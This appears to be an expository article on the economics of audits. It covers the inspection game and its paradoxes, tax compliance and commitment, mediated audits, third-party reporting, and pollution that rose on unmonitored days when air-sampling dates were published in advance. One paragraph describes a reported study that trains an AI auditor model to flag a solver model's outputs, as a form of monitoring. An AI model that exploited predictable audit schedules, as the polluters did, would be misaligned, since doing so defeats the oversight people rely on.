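# Audit Incentives When Compliance Is Publicly Visible and When It Is Hidden

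## The inspection game with hidden and with visible compliance

Audit incentives are the gains and losses that influence whether an auditor checks that someone is obeying a rule, and whether that person or organization obeys it. Economists and game theorists study them wherever one party owes compliance to another, such as a taxpayer to a tax office, a factory to an environmental agency, or a company that trains AI models to a regulator or the public. These incentives depend heavily on what the auditor can see. A visible action is one that the auditor or the public can see without paying for a check, such as whether a restaurant displays its hygiene certificate in the window. A hidden action is one that only a check, a leak or a later outcome can reveal, such as whether the cooks wash their hands.

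The standard model of the hidden case is the inspection game, in which the audited party chooses whether to comply with a rule and the auditor (the "inspector" in much of the literature) chooses whether to pay for a check. The party prefers to comply if the auditor checks and to violate if the auditor does not. The auditor prefers to check if the party violates and to save the cost of checking if the party complies. No pair of fixed choices is stable, because one side always has a reason to switch.

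The model came out of arms control. In 1962 Melvin Dresher, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, asked how an inspector with a limited number of inspections should spread them over a larger number of periods when the other side can count the visits. Michael Maschler changed the game in 1966, as von Stengel (2016) recounts in *Recursive Inspection Games*. Maschler dropped the assumption that one side's loss is the other's gain, since a detected violation is bad for both. The violator is penalized, and the inspector learns that inspections have failed to deter it. He also let the inspector announce a strategy in advance. By the time of the handbook survey *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002), researchers had applied the model to accounting, insurance and environmental surveillance.

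### One game in numbers

The payoffs below are invented, but they illustrate most of the theory. Each cell lists the party's payoff first and the auditor's second.

| | Auditor does not check | Auditor checks |
|---|---|---|
| Party complies | 0, 0 | 0, −1 |
| Party violates | 2, −10 | −8, −6 |

A party that commits a violation gains 2 if the auditor doesn't check and loses 8 if the auditor does. Each check reduces the auditor's payoff by 1. A violation reduces it by 10, and catching the violation recovers 5, so an auditor who checks and finds a violation ends at −10 + 5 − 1 = −6. We assume for now that a check detects any violation.

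Suppose the action is hidden and both sides move at once. Let *p* be the probability that the auditor checks. The party's expected payoff is 2(1 − *p*) − 8*p* = 2 − 10*p* from violating and 0 from complying. These are equal at *p* = 0.2, so the party always violates if *p* is lower and always complies if *p* is higher.

Let *q* be the probability that the party violates. The auditor's expected payoff is −1(1 − *q*) − 6*q* = −1 − 5*q* from checking and −10*q* from not checking. These are equal at *q* = 0.2, so the auditor should always check if *q* is higher than that and never check if it is lower.

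In the game's mixed-strategy equilibrium, the party violates 20% of the time and the auditor checks 20% of the time. This outcome is stable because each side randomises at a rate that leaves the other indifferent between its options. The party's expected payoff is 0, the same as if it always complied, and the auditor's is −2. In 64% of rounds the party complies and the auditor does not check, in 16% the auditor checks a party that has complied, in 16% a violation goes unnoticed, and in 4% the auditor catches a violation. Neither side has to randomise deliberately to produce these figures. They would also arise in a large population of firms where one in five violates and an agency visits one in five.

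### Heavier penalties, fewer checks

If the penalty rises so that a party caught violating loses 18 instead of 8, the violation rate stays at 20%, contrary to intuition. The auditor's payoffs have not changed, so the same violation rate leaves the auditor indifferent, and the auditor still expects −2. The party now compares 2 − 20*p* with 0 and is indifferent at *p* = 0.1, so checking falls by half, to 10%.

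When the penalty goes up, the party at first complies more. Most checks then find nothing, so the auditor checks less often. This makes violating attractive again, and violations rise until they are common enough to make a check worth its cost. That violation rate is the cost of a check to the auditor (1) divided by the amount recovered from a catch (5), or 20%. The party's payoffs determine only the checking rate, which is the gain from an undetected violation (2) divided by the difference between getting away with it and getting caught (10).

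In this version of the game, violations fall only if the auditor's payoffs change. If a check costs 0.5 instead of 1, the violation rate falls to 10% and the auditor's expected payoff is −1. Raising the auditor's gain from catching a violation has a similar effect.

This departs from the older economic account of crime, which goes back to Gary Becker in 1968. Becker's offender weighs the gain from an offence against the probability of punishment times its severity, so a more severe punishment deters. The offender makes the same calculation in the inspection game, but Becker takes the probability of detection as given, whereas in the game the auditor chooses it in response to how much crime there is. The paradox therefore arises only when the auditor is free to check less, and Becker's result holds if the rate of checking is fixed.

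### Announcing the rate in advance

In this literature, commitment means a binding and believed announcement of how often the auditor will check. If the auditor commits to a rate just above 20%, the party does better by complying, so it complies every time. The auditor pays for a check in about one round in five, never finds a violation, and has an expected payoff of about −0.2. This loss is a tenth of the loss in the game without commitment, although the auditor checks almost exactly as often.

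Von Stengel proves the general version, building on Maschler. An inspector who commits first chooses the same inspection rate as in the simultaneous game. The inspected party is indifferent at that rate but complies, because otherwise the inspector could raise the rate by an arbitrarily small amount and give it a strict preference for complying. Its payoff is the same as in the simultaneous game, while the inspector gains because violations stop.

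The promise is hard to keep. Once the party complies, every check costs money and finds nothing, so an auditor free to reconsider would stop checking. The party would anticipate that, and both sides would be back at −2 and 0. Von Stengel describes the inspector as using a roulette wheel, a randomising device whose probability others can verify, and suggests that a treaty could fix an overall frequency of inspection and a public device to go with it. A rate written into law, with a budget that nobody can divert, would bind the auditor in a similar way.

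Commitment also restores the usual effect of penalties. If a party caught violating loses 18, the auditor needs to commit only to an audit rate just above 10%, and the cost of full compliance drops from about 0.2 to about 0.1. Without commitment, the heavier penalty did not benefit the auditor.

Rewarding the auditor for catches, however, can backfire when the auditor announces the audit rate first. In the simultaneous game, paying the auditor an extra 45 for each violation found makes a catch worth 50 in all and lowers the violation rate from 1/5 to 1/50. But an auditor who leads can announce either a rate just above 20%, which brings compliance and a payoff of about −0.2, or a rate just below 20%, which brings a violation every time. With the 45 bounty, the two rates are worth the same to the auditor. With a larger bounty, the auditor prefers the lower rate and earns more from the catches,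 so the violation rate jumps from zero to 100%. Von Stengel's proof excludes this case by assuming that the inspector prefers compliance to violation at the committed rate.

The jump occurs because the model has only one kind of party. Suppose that parties' gains from violating are spread evenly between 0 and 4, and that getting caught still lowers each one's payoff by 10. A leading auditor with a bounty anywhere from 0 to 19 checks 40% of the time and deters everyone. At a bounty of 43, the auditor's best rate is 30%, and a quarter of the parties violate. Stronger incentives to enforce therefore raise the violation rate gradually.

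These bounties are large next to a harm of 10, but the relevant harm is only the part that the auditor itself bears. In the single-party version, the auditor prefers violations once a catch is worth more than five times that harm, so an auditor who bore only a tenth of the damage would start to prefer them at a tenth of the reward. An enforcement agency could plausibly be in this position if it keeps the fines it collects and its staff do not live near the factory.

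### When the auditor can see

The game with visible compliance is the same except that the auditor sees what the party has done before deciding whether to act. The auditor has nothing left to check and only chooses whether to respond, which could mean imposing the penalty, suing or withdrawing a licence, depending on the setting. Assume that a response costs 1 and gains 5, the same figures as before.

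If the party violates, the auditor responds, because responding gives it −6 and letting the violation go gives it −10. The party foresees this and complies, because violating would give it −8 and complying gives it 0. Both sides get 0. In the hidden game, the auditor lost 0.2 under commitment because it had to check at the committed rate whether or not anyone violated. Here it only has to act after a violation, and the threat of a response prevents one.

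Now suppose responding lowers the auditor's payoff by 6 and still adds back only 5. The auditor would end at −11, worse than the −10 from doing nothing. The party again foresees the auditor's choice, so it violates in plain view and collects 2, leaving the auditor at −10. Responding can make the auditor worse off because litigation is slow, because the regulator may depend on the firm for a service it cannot replace, or because the law may give the auditor no power beyond complaint.

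Visibility is not the reason for the −10, because with these payoffs the auditor would not have checked in the hidden game either, and the party would have violated there too. Visibility removes the need to detect violations, but the auditor must still be willing to act on them, as in the hidden game. The auditor does not have to be certain to respond. If the party believes the auditor will respond with probability *r*, violating is worth 2 − 10*r*, so the party complies when *r* exceeds 0.2, the same threshold that applied to the checking rate.

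The remedy also differs. If an auditor could commit in advance to responding, and the party believed it, the party would comply and the auditor would never bear the cost of responding, whether that cost was 6 or 60. But a party that doubts the commitment can test it at little loss to itself. Where the conduct is visible to the public, the response need not come from the official auditor. Customers, courts, journalists and rivals can each supply part of *r*, although each may wait for another to act first.

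### Checks that miss things

We have assumed so far that a check always finds a violation if there is one. Suppose instead that it does so with probability *d*, the detection probability. A violating party checked at rate *p* is then caught with probability *pd*, so its expected payoff from violating is 2 − 10*pd*. The deterrence threshold, the lowest rate of checking at which violating no longer benefits the party, becomes 0.2/*d*.

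| Detection probability | Checking rate needed to deter | Auditor's payoff with commitment | Violation rate without commitment | Auditor's payoff without commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | −0.2 | 20% | −2 |
| 0.5 | 40% | −0.4 | 40% | −4 |
| 0.25 | 80% | −0.8 | 80% | −8 |
| 0.1 | none suffices | −10 | 100% | −10 |

Below *d* = 0.2, the required rate exceeds 100%. Even checking every party every time does not deter violations, because a violator is caught less than one time in five and the gain outweighs the risk. Money spent on more checks of the same quality is wasted. A better check or a heavier penalty helps. For example, raising the loss to 18 lowers the threshold to 0.1/*d*, which makes deterrence possible down to *d* = 0.1.

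The columns without commitment follow from the auditor's incentives. A check that finds violations only half the time recovers 2.5 per violation on average instead of 5, so violations must be twice as common before checking is worthwhile. Poor detection gives the party less to fear from each check and also gives the auditor less reason to carry one out. The percentages in the two columns match only because of the payoffs chosen.

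In practice *d* depends partly on what the inspected party does. Avenhaus and colleagues treat inspection as an extension of statistical hypothesis testing, where the inspector must decide from data whether something is wrong. The problem becomes a game because an inspected party with something to hide can manipulate the data. An auditor who estimates *d* from past successes will tend to overestimate it, because undetected violations are not in the record.

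### How people play it

The claim that penalties change how often inspectors check but not how often people commit violations is surprising enough to need testing. Some field studies of crime find that harsher punishment deters it, while others find no effect. Rauhut and Junker (2009) tested the claim in a laboratory at the University of Leipzig and reported the results in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*. The 196 participants earned money in a knowledge quiz and then kept the same role for 30 rounds. In each round, a computer grouped two people who could steal from each other with two inspectors, one for each potential thief. A theft gained the thief 5 points and cost the victim 10. An inspection cost 5 points and paid 10 if it uncovered a theft. The penalty for a caught thief was 6 points for 15 rounds and 25 points for the other 15.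 Half the sessions started with the lower penalty and half with the higher one.

With these numbers, the equilibrium theft rate is 50% under both penalties, while the inspection rate should fall from 83% under the low penalty to 20% under the high one. The ranges below cover the middle half of the round-by-round averages.

| | Equilibrium | Low penalty first | High penalty first |
|---|---|---|---|
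| Theft, penalty 6 | 50% | 54–66% | 64–72% |
| Theft, penalty 25 | 50% | 33–46% | 44–52% |
| Inspection, penalty 6 | 83% | 48–56% | 54–64% |
| Inspection, penalty 25 | 20% | 31–40% | 42–56% |

When the penalty rose, inspectors checked less often, but the drop was far smaller than the theory predicts. Theft also fell, though the theory predicts it should not, and the penalty affected theft more than inspection. The first deviation can explain the second, because inspectors who check more than predicted under a high penalty make theft unprofitable on average, while those who check less than predicted under a low penalty make it profitable.

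Rauhut and Junker attribute this to people's limited ability to calculate. In their simulations, agents that remember every past encounter and respond to the average settle near the equilibrium rates after large swings. Adding random noise to the agents' decisions makes the penalty affect theft, and a mixture of about half noise and half calculation fits the human data well. They concede that the results depend on the kind of noise they assume, so the simulations show only that bounded rationality could account for the pattern. *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (2009), by Rauhut alone, draws the same conclusion and adds that people learn slowly in this game. It has the same number of subjects, 196, so it is probably a second analysis of the same data rather than a replication.

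The other half of the prediction is that larger rewards for inspectors should reduce theft without changing the inspection rate. In an experiment with 200 people, *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (2015), Rauhut found less theft, as predicted, but also more inspection. People respond to the other side's incentives and also, contrary to equilibrium, to their own. This is fairly good news for anyone designing an enforcement regime, because it means penalties do deter people to some extent, although laxer checking offsets some of the effect. It is unclear how far this applies to organisations. A company with a legal department may well calculate more closely than a person playing 30 rounds in a laboratory, and the equilibrium may describe it better.

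By design, none of those inspectors met the same thief repeatedly, whereas auditors and audited parties often know each other for years. Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2015) studied the repeated case in *Discretionary Sanctions and Rewards in the Repeated Inspection Game*, with an employer who may inspect and an employee who may shirk. Under their payoffs, the one-shot equilibrium rates of inspection and shirking were both 75%. Employers inspected 70% of the time, but employees shirked only about 46% of the time. In theory, repetition can reduce shirking. If the relationship is likely enough to continue, the two sides can sustain an arrangement in which the employer never inspects and the employee shirks only occasionally, because either side can punish a breach by returning to the one-shot equilibrium.

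Nosenzo and colleagues then let employers spend points to punish or reward employees, on top of the wage that a shirker automatically lost if inspected. Each point spent took three points from the employee or gave the employee three. A selfish employer in a single round would never do this, so the one-shot prediction is no change in shirking. When employers could use these tools only after an inspection, shirking fell to 29% with either punishments or rewards. When they could use them without inspecting, punishments worked no better than before, but rewards reduced shirking to 15%. In sessions that required an inspection first and where each point spent changed the employee's payoff by only one, neither tool made a significant difference. Employers kept all the gains from punishment but shared the gains from rewards with employees, which may partly explain why rewards worked better.

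The same game has recently appeared in the training of AI models. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), Agarwal, Lin and colleagues have one model, the solver, answer programming problems while a second, the auditor, decides whether to flag the answer. Training rewards serve as the payoffs. In their equilibrium, the solver's penalty affects only how often the auditor audits, and the auditor's rewards and costs determine how often the solver behaves well. With an audit cost of 1, a reward of 5 for a catch and no penalty for false alarms, their formula gives 80% good behaviour, the complement of the 20% above. They note that models that learn in small steps will not generally settle at this equilibrium, so they use a controller that keeps changing the rewards during training. On Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, they report up to 52% fewer hallucinations on programming benchmarks.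 This is evidence for continually adjusting incentives in one small system, but it does not test whether a heavier penalty alone would have produced laxer auditing.

### Four arrangements

Compliance with most real rules is partly visible and partly hidden, so it helps to distinguish four arrangements by the information the auditor has when deciding whether to act.

When the action is visible, the auditor already knows what the party did, so money spent on inspection adds nothing. The party complies if it thinks the chance of a response is above 20%.

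When the action is hidden and the auditor has no other information, the auditor can't base the decision to check on whether the inspected party complied. To deter violations, the checking rate multiplied by the detection probability must exceed 0.2, and someone must keep the auditor checking when the checks find nothing.

Often the party also makes a report, a visible statement about the hidden fact or action. A violator can file the same report as a party that complied, so a report that nobody checks and that carries no penalty for lying does not change the numbers. Reports begin to matter when filing a false one is itself an offence. If a party caught both violating and lying about it loses 18 instead of 8, the deterrence threshold halves to 10%. Reports matter more if the auditor can use them to choose whom to check, as tax offices do.

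The remaining arrangement is a hidden action with a later visible outcome, such as a fish kill downstream of a factory. Suppose a violation has a 10% chance of producing an outcome that exposes it, and exposure brings the same penalty as a check. The auditor then needs to check only about 11% of the time to deter violations, instead of 20%, and doesn't need to check at all if the chance of exposure is above 20%. The employers in the experiment by Nosenzo and colleagues were in a similar position, because their own earnings showed them after each round whether the employee had worked. Most outcomes are less informative. Fish also die in hot summers, so a factory that kept to its permit may be held responsible for the deaths, and one that violated its permit can blame the weather. The outcome also comes after the harm, sometimes so long after that the party may no longer be able to pay.

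## Tax returns and company accounts: a visible report on hidden facts

A tax office sees the income each taxpayer reports but not their true income, and it can read all the returns before deciding which ones to audit. Most law enforcement agencies receive no comparable reports from the people they police. Reinganum and Wilde point out in *Sequential Equilibrium Detection and Reporting Policies in a Model of Tax Evasion* that the returns distinguish taxpayers from one another, so auditing everyone at the same rate may be a mistake. A company's external auditor is in a similar position, receiving the manager's figures before deciding how thoroughly to check them.

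### The tax compliance game

*The Tax Compliance Game* (Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde, 1986) models how taxpayers and the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) interact. A taxpayer's income is either high or low, and only the taxpayer knows which. The taxpayer files a return, and the IRS reads it and decides whether to pay for an audit. An audit always uncovers the true income, and a taxpayer who has understated it owes the missing tax plus a fine. Some taxpayers, the "habitual compliers", always report honestly. The others are strategic and cheat if they expect to gain by it. The IRS tries to maximize its revenue minus the cost of audits.

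Suppose that 720 of 1,000 taxpayers have low incomes and 280 have high incomes, and that 200 of the high earners are strategic (the figures are again invented). A high earner owes 2 more in tax than a low earner, the fine is 8, and an audit costs the IRS 1. We assume that taxpayers care only about their average gain, whereas Graetz and colleagues allow for taxpayers who dislike risk.

Low earners have no reason to claim a high income, so all 720 report a low one. Nobody would falsely report a high income, so the IRS audits only returns that report a low one. The important number is how many of those returns come from high earners.

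A strategic high earner who reports a low income saves 2 if not audited and loses 8 if audited. The expected gain and loss are equal at an audit rate of 20%, the same threshold as in the basic inspection game. An audit costs the IRS 1 and brings in 10 if it exposes a false return (the tax of 2 plus the fine of 8), so auditing low returns is worthwhile only if more than one in ten is false. With 720 true low returns, the IRS breaks even at 80 false ones.

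In equilibrium, 80 of the 200 strategic high earners report a low income and the other 120 tell the truth. The IRS audits a fifth of the 800 low returns, or 160, and on average catches 16 of the 80 evaders. The audits bring in as much as they cost, 160.

In general, the share of strategic high earners who cheat is (1 − *h*)*c* / [*hs*(*T* + *F* − *c*)]. Here *h* is the share of taxpayers with high incomes, *s* is the share of high earners who are strategic, *T* is the extra tax, *F* is the fine and *c* is the cost of an audit. The IRS audits returns that report low income at the rate *T*/(*T* + *F*).

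Some cheating persists because evaders' returns look the same as those of honest low earners. As in the basic game, the IRS would stop auditing if nobody cheated. Even if all 200 strategic high earners cheated, only about 22% of low returns would be false, so the IRS audits nobody once an audit costs more than about 2.2. It then knows that all 200 are cheating, but finding their returns would cost more than the audits would recover.

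The table changes one feature of the example at a time.

| Change | False returns | Audit rate on low returns | Audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 20% | 160 |
| Fine of 18 instead of 8 | 38 | 10% | 76 |
| Audit cost of 2 instead of 1 | 180 | 20% | 180 |
| Extra tax of 3 instead of 2 | 72 | 27% | 216 |
| 250 strategic high earners instead of 200 | 80 | 20% | 160 |
| Money for only 150 audits | 200 | 16% | 150 |

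A heavier fine now reduces cheating, whereas in the basic inspection game it did not change the violation rate. The fine deters cheating here because the IRS collects it. A larger fine makes each catch worth more, so the IRS is willing to audit a pool of returns with fewer false ones. Graetz and colleagues also tried a version in which the IRS counts only the income it uncovers and ignores fines. A larger fine then changes the audit rate but not the amount of cheating, as in the basic game.

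When audits become more expensive, the IRS conducts more of them. Evasion rises until an audit pays for itself again, so more returns report low income, and the IRS audits the same share of them as before. A higher tax on high incomes reduces evasion because the IRS recovers more from each evader it catches and so has a stronger incentive to audit.

The row about strategic taxpayers is relevant to a concern of Roscoe Egger, then head of the IRS, who thought that habitual honesty was declining. In the model, if 50 habitually honest high earners turn strategic, the number of false returns stays at 80, because each strategic taxpayer cheats less often. So if enough taxpayers were strategic to begin with, moral decline alone can't explain falling compliance. I would not rely heavily on this result, and Graetz and colleagues warned against basing policy on it.

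They were equally cautious about the last row, where a modest budget cut makes every strategic high earner cheat. This happens because 150 audits can't bring the audit rate up to 20%, and with only two possible incomes a taxpayer either cheats completely or not at all. With a continuous range of incomes, a tight budget lowers the audit rate at each level of reported income, and people under-report by somewhat more. The IRS then audits lower reports more often, and everyone understates their income, the rich by less than the poor.

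### When the auditor can commit

Now suppose the IRS announces that it will audit just over 20% of low returns, and taxpayers believe it. All 280 high earners report honestly. The IRS audits about 144 of the 720 low returns and finds no underreporting. It collects 160 more in tax than the 800 low returns would have brought in without audits, and it spends 144 on audits, so commitment is worth 16 to the IRS. The gain is small in this example because fines were already paying for the audits.

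Graetz and colleagues left commitment out of their model because they regarded such announcements as "empty threats." The IRS would rather keep the 144 once the honest returns had arrived.

An auditor who can't commit to auditing may change other terms of the arrangement instead. In *Contracting under Ex Post Moral Hazard and Non-Commitment*, an insurer that can't commit to auditing claims must tolerate some false ones. Its best policy pays more than the loss on large claims and, on average, less than the loss on small ones.

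Khalil (1997), in *Auditing Without Commitment*, studied a buyer whose supplier privately knows whether its costs are high or low. A low-cost supplier is tempted to claim high costs and collect a higher price. Khalil found that a buyer who can't commit to auditing, and is therefore free to skip audits, still audits with a higher probability than one who can commit.

A buyer that can commit to auditing deters every lie, so its audits recover nothing and their whole cost comes out of its profit. It can reduce that cost by ordering less from suppliers who claim high costs, because a smaller order leaves less to gain from lying and so needs less auditing. Without commitment, enough suppliers must lie for the audits to recover their cost, so the buyer's main problem becomes the lies rather than the cost of auditing. Khalil describes this as a trade-off between efficiency and noncompliance, and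 the buyer ends up ordering more from a high-cost supplier than it would if it knew the supplier's costs.

Larger orders go with more frequent audits. Suppose a low-cost supplier saves 1 per unit and, if caught lying, repays the overcharge and pays a fine of 40. On an order of 10 units, a lie gains 10 if it succeeds and loses 40 if an audit exposes it, so the supplier is indifferent between lying and telling the truth at an audit rate of 20%. If the order rises to 12, catching a lie is worth 52 to the buyer instead of 50, so slightly fewer lies are enough to justify an audit. But the larger order also makes lying more tempting, and the audit rate rises to 23%. For an order of 8, the rate would be only 17%.

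### Keeping the report from the auditor

In both the tax game and Khalil's contract, the auditor sees the report directly, and an honest report removes the reason to check it. In *Mediated Audits*, Pollrich (2015) asked whether the auditor would do better with less information. He kept the buyer and supplier but added an impartial mediator. The supplier tells the mediator in confidence whether its costs are high or low. The mediator then picks a contract, partly at random, and makes its terms public. After the supplier delivers, the mediator privately advises the buyer whether to audit, and the buyer may ignore the advice.

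In the best arrangement of this kind, each type of supplier has its own basic contract, which the buyer doesn't audit. The mediator also sometimes gives suppliers of either type one shared contract, the audit contract. When the buyer sees this contract, it doesn't know which type of supplier it is dealing with.

Suppose an audit costs 5, the penalty is 50, and the mediator has given the audit contract to 90 high-cost suppliers and 10 low-cost ones. Auditing all 100 costs 500, and the penalties from the 10 low-cost suppliers bring in 500, so the buyer is just willing to do it. The contract makes low-cost suppliers pay the penalty even though they told the mediator the truth, so its terms as a whole must be good enough that honesty is still their best choice.

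If the buyer could read the reports, it would audit the 10 and skip the 90. A low-cost supplier could then avoid every audit by claiming high costs. Confidentiality gives the buyer a reason to audit the suppliers who claimed high costs, and the prospect of those audits deters false claims.

Pollrich shows that the best arrangement includes audits only if the penalty exceeds a threshold, and that for large penalties no menu of contracts offered directly to the supplier can do as well. This counts against Khalil's contract, which is such a menu. Melumad and Mookherjee showed in 1989 that a government could solve its commitment problem by handing audit decisions to an independent agency and controlling only the agency's budget. Pollrich notes that they, too, compared this arrangement with a government restricted to simple menus, so the advantage of a separate agency may be smaller than it seemed.

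He suggests that consultants could act as the mediator, negotiating the contract and later recommending whether to audit. This seems to me the weak point, because the buyer hires the consultants and would profit from learning what the supplier told them. The scheme therefore replaces a promise to audit with a promise of confidentiality. That promise may be easier to keep, but the model simply assumes it will be kept.

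*The Maximum Punishment Principle and Precision of Audits under Limited Commitment* (Pollrich, 2015), a preliminary companion paper, shows that the buyer can sometimes create the incentive to audit without a mediator. The contract charges an honest high-cost supplier a small penalty, equal to the cost of the audit, whenever an audit takes place, and compensates it in advance through a higher price. The buyer therefore recovers the cost of auditing even if every supplier is honest. An audit that sometimes wrongly penalises a high-cost supplier can have the same effect, because the mistaken penalties help pay for the auditing. So although missed violations weaken an auditor's incentive to check, as the basic game showed, false alarms can strengthen it if the auditor keeps the penalties.

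### Auditors who read the accounts first

In one model of company accounts, it helps if the auditor sees the report. *The Interrelation between Audit Quality and Managerial Reporting Choices* (Patterson, Smith and Tiras, 2018) models a manager, an auditor and a stock market. The manager knows the company's true earnings and reports a figure that may be inflated. Inflating it raises the share price, which benefits the manager, but has personal drawbacks, such as the trouble of overriding internal controls or the loss of reputation. Managers differ in how much these drawbacks bother them, and outsiders can't see the difference. The auditor reads the report and then chooses audit quality, defined as the probability of detecting any bias. Investors see the audited report and set the share price.

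Patterson and colleagues compared this with a benchmark in which the detection probability is fixed regardless of the report. In the benchmark, a higher detection probability reduces bias but doesn't strengthen the market's response to reported earnings. When the auditor chooses audit quality after reading the report, the market's response is always stronger than in the benchmark. This response is their measure of reporting quality, so "better reporting" here means that investors rely more on the reported figure, not necessarily that the figure contains less bias.

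The two can move in opposite directions. If managers face stronger deterrents to biased reporting, they exaggerate less, but the auditor responds by looking less carefully, and the market puts less weight on the report. Patterson and colleagues suggest that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which strengthened the audit committees of US companies, could have had this effect. If the auditor's liability rises instead, audit quality goes up, bias goes down and the market relies on the report more. The auditor and the audited party respond to pressure in the same way in the inspection game.

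Pollrich's model and that of Patterson and colleagues differ on whether auditors should read reports because they assume different reasons for auditing. Pollrich's buyer audits only for the penalties it might collect, and it can infer from an honest report that there are none. The auditor in Patterson and colleagues' model is liable for undetected bias whatever the report looks like, and its fee does not depend on audit quality. Reading the report helps it judge where its liability is greatest.

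The models also differ in how much a report reveals. A supplier with two possible cost levels who reports honestly has told the buyer everything. A manager's report depends on both the true earnings and the manager's willingness to exaggerate, so the auditor can never work out the bias from the report alone and always has something left to investigate.

Pollrich asks how much of the report the auditor should see when someone can design the whole contract. Patterson and colleagues take the payoffs as given and ask whether audit quality should respond to the report, but they don't consider an auditor who sees only part of it. I expect confidentiality to help when the auditor's only motive is recovery, and to do harm when the auditor is penalized for what it misses. No one seems to have tested this directly.

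### When someone else also reports

In all of these models, the audited party is the only source of information until an audit takes place. For most taxpayers, though, employers report wages and banks report interest to the tax office, which can compare these figures with the tax return without an audit.

Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, ran a field experiment with the Danish tax authority on a representative sample of more than 40,000 income tax filers. In the first year, the authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and did not audit the rest. The following year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly selected people in both groups. Because the audits and letters were assigned at random, any later difference in reporting can be attributed to the enforcement.

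The first-year audits found almost no evasion on income that third parties had reported, and substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayer had reported. Overall evasion was modest because third parties report most income in Denmark. In the second year, people who had been audited or had received a letter declared more self-reported income. Neither treatment changed how much they declared of the income reported by employers and banks, because the tax office could already see those figures and there was little evasion left to deter.

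This suggests that many people comply because they cannot cheat, and the tax compliance game helps to explain why that matters so much. Suppose that third parties now report the incomes of 90% of each group in the example of 1,000 taxpayers. The tax office can set those returns aside, which leaves 72 low earners and 28 high earners. Of the high earners, 20 are strategic. By the same calculation as before, 8 of them cheat and the office carries out 16 audits, so evasion and auditing both fall by 90%.

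If 100 of the 200 strategic high earners became honest, the number of false returns would still be 80. The tax office couldn't tell which ones had become honest, and the other 100 would cheat more often. Third-party reports reduce evasion in the model because they also clear the honest low earners, among whom the evaders were hiding.

The experiment supports the theory's account of how taxpayers respond to enforcement better than its prediction about tax rates. Kleven and colleagues found that higher marginal tax rates slightly increased evasion of self-reported income, whereas in the tax compliance game a higher tax reduces cheating. However, that prediction depends on the tax office auditing more when there is more to recover, and audits in the experiment were random. The experiment is therefore a fair test of how taxpayers respond to enforcement, but it provides little evidence about the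 full game, in which the tax office also responds to taxpayers.

Whether an employer or bank reported someone's income wasn't random either. Wages differ from small-business takings in many ways besides who reports them, and people who want to evade tax may prefer self-employment. The gap in evasion between the two kinds of income is so large that I doubt these differences explain all of it, but the randomisation doesn't rule that out.

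The second source also has to be independent. An employer that deducts wages from its taxable profit has a reason to report them in full, which makes collusion with employees less attractive. But if the employer keeps some of its sales off the books, it can pay wages from that cash, and the employer and employee can then report the same false figure.

When neither party to a transaction reports it, even a thorough audit may miss the income. Graetz and colleagues raised this problem with the random, line-by-line audits that the IRS used in the 1980s to decide which returns to select for audit. Taxpayers could conceal cash income from those auditors, and the programme generally missed people who filed no return, so estimates based on it understated evasion. The Danish audits can also miss cash income, so the evasion rate they produced is best read as a lower bound.

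People can also move to work that nobody reports. A wage earner can take cash jobs at weekends, or leave employment for a trade whose customers don't report their payments. Graetz and colleagues cite earlier models in which people divide their time between reported and unreported work. Broader third-party reporting could push some work into the unreported market while the evasion rate on reported wages stayed near zero. An experiment that follows existing filers from one year to the next is not designed to detect such a shift, because it might take a decade and some of the people involved would never file a return.

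## Air-quality monitoring on a published timetable

US counties with air monitors have often known the dates of their checks up to a year ahead, whereas taxpayers don't know whether the tax office will audit their returns. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets national limits on particulate matter, the fine dust and soot that people breathe in. State and local agencies run the monitors, and the EPA uses the readings to decide whether each county meets the limits. Many monitors draw air through a filter, which someone must collect and send to a laboratory. To save money, the EPA let many sites sample only one day in six, and at the end of each year it published the sampling dates for the next.

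Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, estimated that sampling only one day in six saved about $12 million a year, a quarter of the cost of the whole particulate network. Counties had much more at stake. If a county exceeded a limit, it faced stricter permits, new factories there had to install the cleanest available technology regardless of cost, and a long-running violation could block federal approval of highway projects. Local governments therefore had a strong reason to want clean air on sampling days and a weaker one on the other five, when the EPA had no reading.

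### What the satellite recorded

Hidden pollution is usually hard to study because nobody measures it. Zou used data from a NASA satellite that passes over the United States at about 10:30 every morning, whether or not the ground monitors are sampling. The satellite records how much particles in the air dim the sunlight, in squares of 10 by 10 kilometres. Its readings are cruder than a monitor's filter measurements because they cover the whole column of air at a single moment, but the two correlate strongly.

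From 2001 to 2013, the air near 1,193 sites on the six-day schedule held on average 1.6% more particles on unmonitored days than on monitored ones, about the same as the difference between weekdays and weekends. Particle levels were flat across the five unmonitored days and dropped on the sampling day. Weekly traffic patterns can't explain the drop, because a six-day cycle moves through the days of the week, and adjusting for the weather did not change the estimate.

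The gap appeared only where someone had a reason to create it. Zou found none around sites that sampled every day, or around more than 800 monitors for other hazardous pollutants, most of which followed the six-day calendar but had no legal limit to enforce. When the EPA's network lost a six-day site, which happened 490 times, the gap there fell from 2.1% to roughly zero, measured on the dates when the site would have sampled.

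These retirements also help to show whether polluters had moved emissions from monitored days to unmonitored ones, leaving the total unchanged, or had cut emissions on monitored days without making up for it later. Pollution around the retired sites rose by about 2.4% on the former sampling dates, relative to similar sites in the same state that stayed open, and changed little on other days. This suggests that the monitoring schedule had actually reduced pollution, though only on one day in six. The estimate becomes less precise once Zou allows for separate trends at the two groups of sites.

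The average gap of 1.6% is small, but the gap varied a lot. It exceeded 7% when a county's average for fine particles in the previous month had been above 15 micrograms per cubic metre, the annual limit at the time. When the previous month had been clean, there was no gap. If a 7% gap had lasted all year and ground-level air had followed the satellite measure, a site that averaged 15 on its sampling days would have had a true average of about 15.9, and would have passed when it should have failed. The actual bias was probably smaller, because the gap came and went and the legal test averaged three years of data.

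It is less clear who was responsible. A single factory among many gains little by cutting its emissions for a day and seldom sees last month's readings, whereas the local air agency sees them routinely. Zou therefore looked at 6,232 public warnings from 2004 to 2013, in which cities asked people to drive less and save energy because they expected dirty air. Warnings were about 10% more likely to begin on sampling days, which amounts to roughly 100 extra warnings.

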